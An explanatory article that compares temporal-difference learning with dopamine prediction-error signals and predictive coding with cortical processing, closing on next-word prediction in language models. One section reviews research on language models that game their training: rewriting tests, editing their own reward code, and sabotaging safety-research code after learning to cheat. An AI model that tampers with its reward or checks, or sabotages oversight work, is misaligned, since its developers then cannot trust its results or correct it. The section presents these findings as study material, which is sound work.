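In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a number called the reward, which is higher when things go well. One of the field's central methods, temporal-difference learning, repeatedly computes how much better or worse events turn out than the program predicted. Many dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release dopamine across large parts of the brain, fire in nearly the same pattern. Researchers usually cite this as the closest match between a machine learning method and a brain process. Three decades of experiments have largely supported the match, though some results conflict with it.

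### The temporal-difference error

A state is the situation at one moment. Its value is the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(t) = E\left[r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2 r(t+2) + \dots\right]$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, $E$ is the average over everything that might happen, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. To check such a prediction directly, an animal or a program would have to wait for all the rewards and then remember which earlier predictions to correct. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by checking each prediction against the next one. If the predictions are right, the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. Any gap is the error:

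$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state})$$

The program then adds $\alpha\delta$ to the state's value, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice with a reward value of 1 follows one step later. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The value of waiting for the light stays at 0 because the light comes rarely and without warning.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
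|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| After learning | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The first drop of juice is unexpected, so it produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.5. After enough trials, the light's value reaches 1, and the error occurs when the light appears instead of when the juice arrives. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

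For longer delays, Schultz, Dayan and Montague divided the time after the light into many short steps, each with its own adjustable weight (*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, 1997). They had to assume these steps because, as they admitted, almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such a period. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

### From psychology to computing and back

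The idea of a prediction error came from experiments on conditioning. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that if a rat has learned that a light predicts an outcome, and a sound then accompanies the light before the same outcome, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It ruled out the view that animals link any events that occur close together in time, because the sound and the outcome occurred close together and the rat barely linked them.

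Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the result into a formula in 1972. The change in a cue's associative strength depends on the difference between the outcome, $\lambda$, and the combined prediction from all the cues present:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right)$$

If the light already predicts food worth 1, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0 and the sound gains nothing. However, the formula does not represent time within a trial. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning by extending the formula to events that unfold moment by moment. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how programmers then used this method to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level.

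Neuroscientists borrowed the algorithm in the 1990s, and not everyone welcomed it. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalls seven rejections before a first paper appeared in 1996.

Sutton and Barto drew on animal behaviour, so their algorithm's ability to reproduce blocking is weak evidence about brains. Its match to recordings of dopamine neurons is stronger evidence, because they didn't design it to fit those recordings. By contrast, the designers of the grid cell models had put the crucial ring into the training targets.

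### What the neurons do

Schultz and colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that had to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. In untrained monkeys, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its normal rate at the time the juice would have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between to trigger the fall. These responses match the signs in the table above.

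The match had limits from the start. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed each response. The neurons didn't distinguish apple from juice, and they mostly ignored unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that learning from one number for everything would work poorly in a complicated world, because an animal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

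They also cited an experiment that delivered the juice half a second early or late. The burst came back in both cases, but firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. Taken literally, a model with one weight for each moment after the light predicts a dip in both cases, because the expectation stays in place after early juice. To fix this, modellers had to add the reasonable assumption that early juice cancels the expectation, and they later added many other assumptions.

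### Making the neurons fire

Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. They first taught rats that a sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. Since the sound already fully predicted the sugar, the rats should have learned nothing about the light. In one group, the laser made dopamine neurons fire for a second each time the sugar arrived, imitating a positive error.

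When the light later appeared without laser or sugar, these rats went to the sugar port more than two control groups did. One control group lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the other had received the same stimulation between trials instead. The difference was clear on the first test trial but was not quite statistically significant across all three (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel negative errors. They replaced the sugar with plain water, or withheld it, and stimulated the neurons when the rats expected sugar. The stimulated rats kept responding to the cue much longer. Some of the effect remained a day later with the laser off. In a separate test, rats showed no preference for a flavour of sugar water that had come with stimulation, so the laser had probably not just made the sugar more attractive.

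The sessions without the laser are the most convincing, because dopamine may also drive behaviour directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that mice's anticipatory licking followed their dopamine responses more closely than it followed the value the cue should have had. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that stimulation also changed how monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to a picture. The neurons came to respond more strongly if optogenetic stimulation had accompanied the juice that followed the picture.

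A dopamine burst at the right time is enough to produce learning, but this doesn't show that natural bursts carry the quantity $\delta$, since any theory in which dopamine controls learning predicts much the same result. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, found evidence against the simplest reading of dopamine as $\delta$. In the formula, a positive error adds value to whatever came before. But when they stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, the earlier cues did not gain value. Instead, the rats learned which event followed each cue, whether or not that event was a reward.

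### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Standard temporal-difference learning stores one average of future reward for each state. Around 2017 engineers at DeepMind developed distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole range of rewards that might follow. This improved game-playing programs. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, asked whether dopamine neurons do something similar.

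One way to learn a distribution is to keep many predictions and let each react differently to good and bad surprises:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases} \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, prediction $i$ settles where upward and downward steps balance, at $10\,\alpha_i^{+}/(\alpha_i^{+} + \alpha_i^{-})$. Equal learning rates give 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, and one that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 therefore produces a negative error in the first predictor and a positive error in the second.

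From this, Dabney and colleagues predicted that dopamine neurons would differ in the reward size at which they switch from a dip to a burst, and that neurons with a higher switching point would amplify positive errors more relative to negative ones. The standard theory does not make this prediction. They found both patterns in recordings from mice that received drops of juice in seven unpredictable sizes, and could roughly reconstruct the spread of rewards from the neurons' responses. The recordings already existed, which is a slight weakness, but random variation between cells would not explain the link between the two properties. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same link in neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe. Those neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, as the distributional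 theory requires. An unexpected prediction that proves correct is among the strongest kinds of evidence for a shared mechanism.

### Learning backwards from rewards

The most direct challenge is that dopamine may signal something else that only looks like a prediction error in the usual experiments. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn mainly by looking back. When a reward arrives, the animal asks which cues tend to come before rewards more often than chance would allow. It can then turn the answer into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

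$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \, P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

If a cue precedes 80 per cent of rewards, and in any given minute the chance of a reward is 0.1 and the chance of the cue is 0.2, then a reward follows the cue with probability 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4. On this account, a dopamine burst marks an event whose cause is worth learning. In simulations the model reproduced blocking and other classic results, so those results can't show which of the two theories is right.

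Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests on which the theories disagree. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. In the simplest test, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar water at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. The prediction error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. But the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the start. The response was also larger after a long wait, whereas the prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

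In another test, Jeong and colleagues taught mice that sugar followed a tone by 3 seconds, then permanently changed the delay to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking. Temporal-difference learning predicts a smaller dopamine response to the tone, because the reward is further away, and a dip at 3 seconds, when the reward used to arrive. But the response to the tone barely changed, and there was no dip. The researchers also trained mice on two cues in a row and suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning predicts that these mice would fail to learn, but all of them learned.

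One of Jeong and colleagues' negative results is less secure. Temporal-difference learning with many small steps implies that the burst should move gradually backwards from reward to cue during training. They didn't see this shift, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported one in the same year. Jeong and colleagues also concede that they can't rule out every version of the older theory, because a modeller can choose the states freely. They say this freedom makes the theory unfalsifiable at present, which is a fair complaint but doesn't make the theory wrong.

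Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave the main reply in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to associate a cue with reward, then added extra rewards. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both fell when the extra rewards came unannounced, but neither changed when another cue announced them. In both cases many rewards arrived without the original cue before them, so an animal that learns by looking back from each reward to the cue before it should have weakened the original association either way.

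Temporal-difference learning easily accounts for the unannounced rewards if waiting has a value of its own. If sugar might arrive at any moment and waiting is worth 0.4, the error at the cue in the earlier example falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Qian and colleagues could account for the full pattern only with a suitable representation of the time between trials, so the model's predictions again depend heavily on the choice of states.

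*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward-looking account by suggesting that mice may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly the same cue. Every announced reward would then still follow what the mice treat as partly the same cue, which would protect the original association. This is plausible, but defenders of the new theory criticise the old one for adding assumptions of this kind.

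The newest experiments are harder to explain by adjusting the reward prediction error model. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave two groups of mice the same pairing of tone and sugar, with trials about 60 seconds apart in one group and 600 seconds apart in the other. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had, in effect, added nothing.

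Burke and colleagues checked whether the longer gaps helped for some other reason. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly, so the number of trials per day wasn't responsible. When the team kept the tone's timing the same but rewarded it only half the time, the gap between rewards doubled, and the mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of about 90. In these mice, the dopamine dip at a missing reward appeared late, after about 107 unrewarded trials, compared with 25 for the response to the tone. Under the standard theory, the two should develop together because both come from the value of the cue.

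Burke and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning can fit the data if the learning rate grows with the time between rewards. They object that nothing in temporal-difference learning explains why the rate should grow, whereas a model that updates only when a reward arrives does explain it. This is a strong result, but it comes from the same laboratory as the 2022 challenge, and the dispute needs more evidence from other laboratories.

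Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it. They also describe a middle position, in which dopamine signals prediction errors about many features of an event as well as its value. This would fit Sharpe and colleagues' finding that rats learned what followed a cue even when there was no reward.

### How far the match goes

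Animals and temporal-difference programs match well at Marr's computational level, because both learn to predict reward from earlier events and use the predictions to choose what to do. Even Jeong and colleagues' model produces a prediction of reward, so animals and programs would still share this function if that model were correct.

At the algorithmic level, the evidence for a prediction error signal in trained animals is much stronger than the evidence about how they learn. In simple tasks, dopamine in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens rises, disappears and dips roughly where $\delta$ does, and the distributional results are hard to explain as coincidence. But the standard algorithm mispredicts the speed of learning and several details of how responses develop. "Same algorithm" is a fair grade for computing some kind of prediction error, but it is premature for temporal-difference learning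 as a whole.

The evidence does not yet support the label "same implementation". Schultz and colleagues sketched a circuit in which dopamine neurons add a reward signal to a signal for the change in predicted reward, but assumed the form of those inputs. Neuroscientists have since found that dopamine neurons with different targets behave differently, and that the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error at all.

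### How language models use reward

Developers also train large language models with reinforcement learning, usually after the model has learned to predict text. The model writes an answer, and a program or a second model scores it. In one common method the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each. The result is called the advantage, $A$. It scales the change to the model's weights, $\theta$:

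$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model writes that answer, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move each weight to raise that probability. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while the others each have an advantage of −0.25 and become less likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change, much as a monkey learns nothing from a drop of juice it fully predicted.

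That resemblance is real, but it is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's formula than to the temporal-difference error. The method compares the reward for a whole answer with an average, and doesn't make a series of predictions in which each is corrected using the next. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), by contrast, usually trains a second network to predict the reward as the answer unfolds, and computes temporal-difference errors from those predictions. So whether the dopamine comparison applies depends on which method the developers used.

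Even where reward prediction error applies to a language model, the signal has a different effect than it does in the brain. Dopamine reaches many cells at once, and its effect on each synapse depends on local conditions. In a language model, backpropagation computes a separate change for every weight. A typical language model also receives no reward once training ends, while an animal's dopamine neurons keep firing for life. We can therefore learn little about how reward affects a language model from evidence in monkeys and mice.

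### Does a trained system want reward?

In everyday speech a reward is something a person wants, so people easily assume that a system trained with reward will seek it. Some AI safety researchers feared that a capable system would therefore seize control of whatever produces its reward. Alex Turner objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza without the reward.

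Turner argues that during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations may concern pizza, tidy code, or pleasing the user, and none of them has to represent reward. The model usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. If a system has never earned reward by tampering with the source of the reward, training hasn't strengthened a habit of tampering. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", the same remedy as McDermott's G0034.

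Critics object that the claim doesn't hold for all of reinforcement learning, since some systems plan by working out which action will bring the most reward, and those do aim at it. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO that adjust behaviour directly. The note leaves out systems that plan with learned values, like the brain in Steven Byrnes's account of its reward circuits. Critics also object that "optimization target" is ambiguous, because the training algorithm can have reward as its target while the trained model has some other goal.

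For language models, the most important objection is that training can strengthen reward-seeking itself. A capable model may be able to recognise that it is in training and infer what the scorer will accept. If that reasoning raises its score, training reinforces it like any other reasoning that does. Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks reward, but it doesn't rule out that outcome.

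Evidence from animals counts less against Turner than it first seems to. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways, and Schultz and colleagues note that the rats often choose this over food and sex. *Two notions of a goal* points out, however, that learning and acting happen together in creatures that never stop learning, but not in a system whose training has ended. Each press of the bar immediately strengthens the rat's habit. A language model in use has no such signal to pursue unless its developers keep training it.

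Studies of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, support parts of both positions. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, progressing from easily found tricks, such as echoing a user's political views, to more serious ones, such as altering a checklist. They then gave the model access, for the first time, to the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in well under 1 per cent of trials, despite having no training on that trick. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Turner, although the rate is far too low to count as "reliably".

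Most reward hacking is less informative. Turner's definition depends on whether a model would choose reward over solving the problem, and a model that can't solve a programming problem and rewrites the tests to pass didn't have that choice. It may also have learned to make the tests pass as a goal in itself, rather than as a way to get a high score.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to separating the reward from what a model learns from it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), they trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere, such as by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The models earned the same reward in both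 cases, so reward alone can't explain the difference in behaviour.

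## Predictive coding

The dopamine findings concern errors in predicting only reward. Predictive coding is a broader theory, in which the whole cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) constantly predicts its own input and passes on mainly the part it failed to predict. Engineers had used the name decades earlier for a method of compressing signals. Machine learning researchers now use it for a method of training neural networks and, more loosely, for systems that learn by predicting what comes next.

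| Use of the name | What predicts what | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal compression | Earlier parts of a signal predict the next part | The sender transmits it instead of the signal |
| Theory of cortex | Higher areas predict activity in lower areas | Lower areas send it upwards, where it corrects the predictions |
| Training algorithm | Each layer of a network predicts the next layer | It shifts the units' activity, then changes the weights |
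| Loose uses | The context so far predicts what comes later | Backpropagation uses it to train the network |

Contrastive predictive coding, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018, belongs in the last row. It trains a network to pick the true continuation of an input, such as a recording, from a set of decoys. It shares the broad task of learning by prediction with the theory of cortex, but not the theory's steps, since no units carry errors from layer to layer while the network runs.

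### From compression to cortex

*Bio-Inspired Artificial Neural Networks based on Predictive Coding* (Casnici, Frenkel and Dauwels, 2025) traces predictive coding to Peter Elias's work on compression in the 1950s. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 100, 101, 103 and 103. If each pixel serves as the prediction for the next, the sender can transmit 100 followed by the differences 1, 2 and 0. Small numbers take fewer bits, and the receiver recovers the row by adding each difference to the previous pixel.

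In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that brains face a similar pressure, because firing uses energy and redundant signals waste it. *Predictive Coding*, a review of the theory by Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), describes the first concrete model, which Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed for the retina in 1982. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a point's surroundings predict its brightness. Many retinal cells respond to the difference between a point and its surroundings, as they would if they subtracted that prediction. "Same algorithm" is a fair grade here, since the retina and the compression scheme both subtract a prediction and send the remainder. But feedback from higher brain areas is central to the later theory, and the retinal model doesn't need it.

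In 1992, David Mumford noted that connected areas of cortex almost always send signals in both directions, and that the two pathways start in different layers of the cortex. He proposed that the higher area feeds a template back to the lower area, which sends up only what the template fails to match.

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small working network on this plan in 1999. It reproduced end-stopping, in which a visual neuron fires for a short bar but not for a long one that extends well outside its patch of the visual field. They explained this by proposing that higher areas predict that a bar will continue, so a long bar leaves less error than a short one. However, end-stopping was already known, and inhibition between neighbouring cells can also produce it.

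Karl Friston then recast the theory as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the brain works out the most probable causes of its sensations. His version weights each error by its precision, or how reliable the signal is. He also extended the theory to action under the name active inference, which some researchers propose as a way to build safe AI.

### How the training algorithm works

In a predictive coding network, each unit has an activity and an error, which is the gap between that activity and the previous layer's prediction of it. The energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

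$$F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert x_\ell - f_\ell(x_{\ell-1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the activity of layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is the prediction of $x_\ell$ from the previous layer. During training, the algorithm fixes the first layer at the input and the last layer at the correct answer. It then lowers the energy in two phases. First it adjusts the activities of the layers in between while the weights stay constant, which is called inference or settling. Then it adjusts the weights.

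A chain of three units shows both phases. The input is 1 and the correct output is 4. Each unit's prediction for the next is its own activity times a weight. The first weight is 1 and the second is 2. An ordinary forward pass sets the middle unit to 1 and gives an output of 2, which is 2 too low.

The middle unit now has two influences on it. Its own error pulls it back towards the value the input predicts, and the output error pushes it towards whatever would have predicted the output better:

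$$\Delta x_1 = \gamma\,(-e_1 + w_2 e_2)$$

With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.1, the first step is 0.1 × (−0 + 2 × 2) = 0.4.

| Stage | Middle activity | Middle error | Output error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After one settling step | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| After settling completely | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At 1.8 the two influences balance, because 0.8 = 2 × 0.4. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity at one end and the error at the other:

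$$\Delta w_\ell = \alpha\, e_\ell\, x_{\ell-1}$$

For a learning rate $\alpha$ of 1, the first weight changes by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the second by 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72.

Neuroscientists like this rule because it is local, and synapses seem to change mostly according to the activity of the two cells they connect. In backpropagation, the change to an early weight depends on all the weights after it. In predictive coding, information from later layers reaches the early weight as the network settles, so the change depends only on values next to that weight.

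Predictions in the training algorithm usually run in the opposite direction from those in the theory of cortex. In the work of Rao, Ballard and Friston, abstract causes predict sensations, so a label such as "cat" would predict an image. In most networks that researchers compare with backpropagation, the image predicts the label.

### Three routes to backpropagation

Backpropagation would change the weights in the example by 4 and 2, whereas predictive coding changes them by 0.8 and 0.72. The changes differ in proportion as well as size. But several researchers have found conditions under which predictive coding gives the same changes as backpropagation, or nearly the same.

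In the first case, which Whittington and Bogacz (2017) found, settling has to start from the forward pass, and the output error has to count for much less than the errors inside the network. The activities then barely move from their starting values, which are the values backpropagation uses. If the output error in the chain counts for a hundredth as much and the learning rate is a hundred times higher, the weights change by 3.85 and 2.00.

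*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the result from simple layered networks to essentially any differentiable program. This version relies on what later papers call the fixed prediction assumption, under which activities change during settling but predictions stay at their forward-pass values. In the chain, the output error therefore remains 2, and the middle unit settles at 5, where its own error of 4 balances 2 × 2.

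Yuhang Song, Tommaso Salvatori and colleagues obtained exact backpropagation in a fixed number of steps. Their method starts from the forward pass, uses a step size of 1, and changes each layer's weights when the error first reaches that layer. In the chain, the second weight changes immediately. The middle unit then jumps from 1 to 5, and the first weight changes. A brain using this method would need a way to time each layer's changes.

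| Method | Middle activity used for its error | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | None | 4 | 2 |
| Standard predictive coding | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Output error counts for a hundredth | 1.04 | 3.85 | 2.00 |
| Fixed predictions | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Timed weight changes | 5 | 4 | 2 |

### Backpropagation with extra steps

Rosenbaum (2021) examined how the fixed prediction assumption affects the algorithm in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. With a step size of 1, each layer's error stays at zero until the error from the next layer arrives, then changes only once. Removing the steps in which nothing changes leaves exactly the same calculation as backpropagation. Any circuit that could run this version of predictive coding could therefore run backpropagation, so it is hard to see why this version should be more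 biologically plausible.

Smaller step sizes change the intermediate steps but not the total change in the weights. The assumption also removes other features of the theory. Rosenbaum showed that precision weighting inside the network no longer affects learning, even though precision is prominent in Friston's account.

Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023), in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, reach a similar conclusion from a Bayesian perspective. Once the predictions are fixed, the activities no longer settle on the most probable causes of the input. They derive the same equations from backpropagation by writing its errors as the resting point of a dynamical process. They also consider Whittington and Bogacz's condition biologically unrealistic, because exact agreement requires an infinite ratio between the strengths of the errors.

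Predictive coding may still have one advantage over backpropagation. Backpropagation reuses the strengths of the forward connections to send errors back, and critics have long doubted that a brain could copy those strengths to a separate pathway. Zahid and colleagues explain that predictive coding has a milder version of this problem, in which the connections between the same two cells must be equally strong in both directions. Since the synapses in both directions have access to the activity of both cells, a simple learning rule could change them equally, and a gradual decay of all strengths would remove any initial difference.

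The direction of prediction raises a further difficulty. Zahid and colleagues report that when networks predict images from labels, as the theory of cortex suggests, they correctly classify at most about 80 per cent of MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Even simple ordinary networks do far better. The predictive coding networks that classified well predicted labels from images instead.

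Beren Millidge, first author on the 2020 paper, had come to agree with much of this by March 2023. In *Thoughts on future of PC*, Millidge called the work on approximating backpropagation "largely a dead end", because its assumptions bring back the implausible features of backpropagation. Millidge recommended studying standard predictive coding without those assumptions, since it may learn better from small amounts of data or from a continuous stream, but described the evidence for this as preliminary.

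### Speed and depth

Zahid and colleagues concluded that none of the versions of predictive coding they examined can be faster than backpropagation on the same problem. Researchers had hoped for a speedup because every layer can settle at the same time, but the team proved that the error moves back only one layer per step, so a network needs at least as many steps as the error has layers to cross. In Rosenbaum's tests, a small network took 8 seconds to train on MNIST with backpropagation and 31 seconds with standard predictive coding. On a larger network, standard predictive coding failed to learn. The version with fixed predictions learned but took 848 seconds, compared with 58 for backpropagation.

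Depth was a more serious obstacle. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identified two reasons why deep predictive coding networks are hard to train. Signals may shrink towards zero or grow without limit as they pass through many layers, a problem that also affects backpropagation. The energy also becomes steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so steps small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep directions make very slow progress in the flat ones.

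Innocenti and colleagues solved only the signal problem, by scaling down what each layer adds. In a network 512 units wide and 128 layers deep, the factor is about 1/√(512 × 128), or 1/256. This was enough to train 128-layer networks, which reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, they reached about 89 per cent in fewer than fifteen passes.

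Innocenti and colleagues proved that a simplified linear version of these networks makes the same weight changes as backpropagation when the network is much wider than it is deep. But their deepest networks were only four times as wide as they were deep, and in their linear tests the match broke down during training. Accuracy also fell when they allowed only one settling step. The settling therefore seems to have helped, at least on these easy tasks.

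*SpatialPC* (2026) cites three other 2026 papers on deep predictive coding. One, by Chang Qi and colleagues, attributes the usual failure beyond about seven layers to errors that differ exponentially in size from layer to layer, and rebalances those errors. Depth is now a weaker objection than it was in 2023, but none of this work brings predictive coding near the scale of a large language model.

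Special hardware might change the speed comparison. A graphics chip has to simulate settling step by step, whereas a suitable analogue circuit could settle physically, the way connected springs come to rest. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, found few implementations on brain-inspired chips. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) reports a speed advantage but describes the wider question as still under debate. Even a clear speed advantage would show only that predictive coding is useful for engineering, not that the cortex uses it.

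### Does the cortex do this?

The cortical theory predicts that the same stimulus will produce a larger response when it is unexpected. In the classic test, the oddball experiment, people hear one tone repeatedly and occasionally a different one. The rare tone produces a stronger brain response, which Risto Näätänen and colleagues described in 1978.

Adaptation offers a simpler explanation that doesn't require prediction. Neurons respond less after repeated use, so cells tuned to the common tone become more fatigued than cells tuned to the rare one. To separate the two accounts, experimenters also play the rare tone among many different tones, each equally rare, so that it is just as infrequent but breaks no pattern. Gloria Parras, Manuel Malmierca and colleagues used this control in rodents in 2017. Part of the extra response remained, and this part increased from the midbrain to the cortex.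 Adaptation therefore explains some of the effect but probably not all of it.

A response to a missing stimulus should be harder to explain by adaptation, because there is no new stimulus to excite unadapted neurons. In 2016 Aris Fiser, Georg Keller and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual corridor with the same patterns always in the same places. When they left out an expected pattern, some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly. This is good evidence that the visual cortex predicts what comes next, but it doesn't show that those neurons subtract a prediction from the input and send the difference to higher areas.

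Other responses that look like prediction errors are ambiguous. Keller's group had earlier found neurons that respond when the visual scene stops moving while a mouse is still running, as if the brain had predicted the scene's motion from the mouse's running. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued in 2021 that a preference for particular visual features could explain such responses, since many of the neurons responded when the scene stopped whether or not the mouse was running.

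The hardest test so far separated the effects of surprise from those of adaptation. Jacob Westerberg, André Bastos and colleagues repeatedly showed mice and monkeys three identical images followed by a different one, until the change was entirely predictable. They then occasionally made the fourth image the same as the others. Predictive coding implies a strong response to this surprising repetition, while adaptation implies a weak one. In a 2024 preprint, they reported that neurons in sensory cortex behaved as adaptation implies, and that signs of surprise appeared mainly in higher areas. This conflicts with the standard theory, in which errors begin in sensory areas and travel upwards.

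The mouse recordings came from OpenScope, a programme in which the Allen Institute runs experiments proposed by outside scientists and shares the data. In 2025 a large group of researchers proposed a further OpenScope experiment to test whether unexpected images, missing images and mismatches with the animal's own movement involve the same neurons and circuits. The comparison is badly needed because laboratories have tended to study one kind of surprise each and treat the results as evidence for a single theory.

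Surprise may also be a poor guide to the errors the theory predicts. Rosenbaum computed prediction errors in a large image network and found them even when the label was correct, though a wrong label produced much larger errors overall. When a photograph of a triceratops was labeled "triceratops", the errors were largest on the animal. Errors in these models measure how activity would have to change to fit the label better, which is not quite what surprise ordinarily means.

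In a 2023 essay, Millidge defends predictive coding as falsifiable and as the best-supported general theory of the brain. But he points out that the linear version can be rewritten without explicit error signals, so an experiment that finds no error neurons rules out only one way the brain could implement the theory. This flexibility also weakens the positive evidence, since many circuits could produce a larger response to something unexpected. Cortical responses depend on context and expectation, but it is unknown whether the cortex settles and learns by the steps of the training algorithm, so it would be premature to say that the two use the same algorithm.

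### Predicting the next word

A large language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of text) a probability. During training, its error is the surprisal of the word that actually follows:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

During training, a language model's error on each word is the word's surprisal, which is 2 bits if the model gave the word a probability of 1/4 and 10 bits if it gave it 1/1024. Backpropagation uses this error to adjust the weights. In ordinary use, the model doesn't compute this error. It takes in the whole next word, whereas a predictive coding network would pass on mainly what it had failed to predict. So even if people constantly predict words, a language model would share that function but not necessarily the algorithm.

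Ariel Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known case for a shared function in 2022. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons listened to a 30-minute podcast. Goldstein's team used regression to predict the electrical activity from the numbers that the language model GPT-2 uses to represent each word. The regression worked even for activity several hundred milliseconds before the word began, as if the brain had already started to represent it. Activity after the word also varied with the probability GPT-2 had assigned to it.

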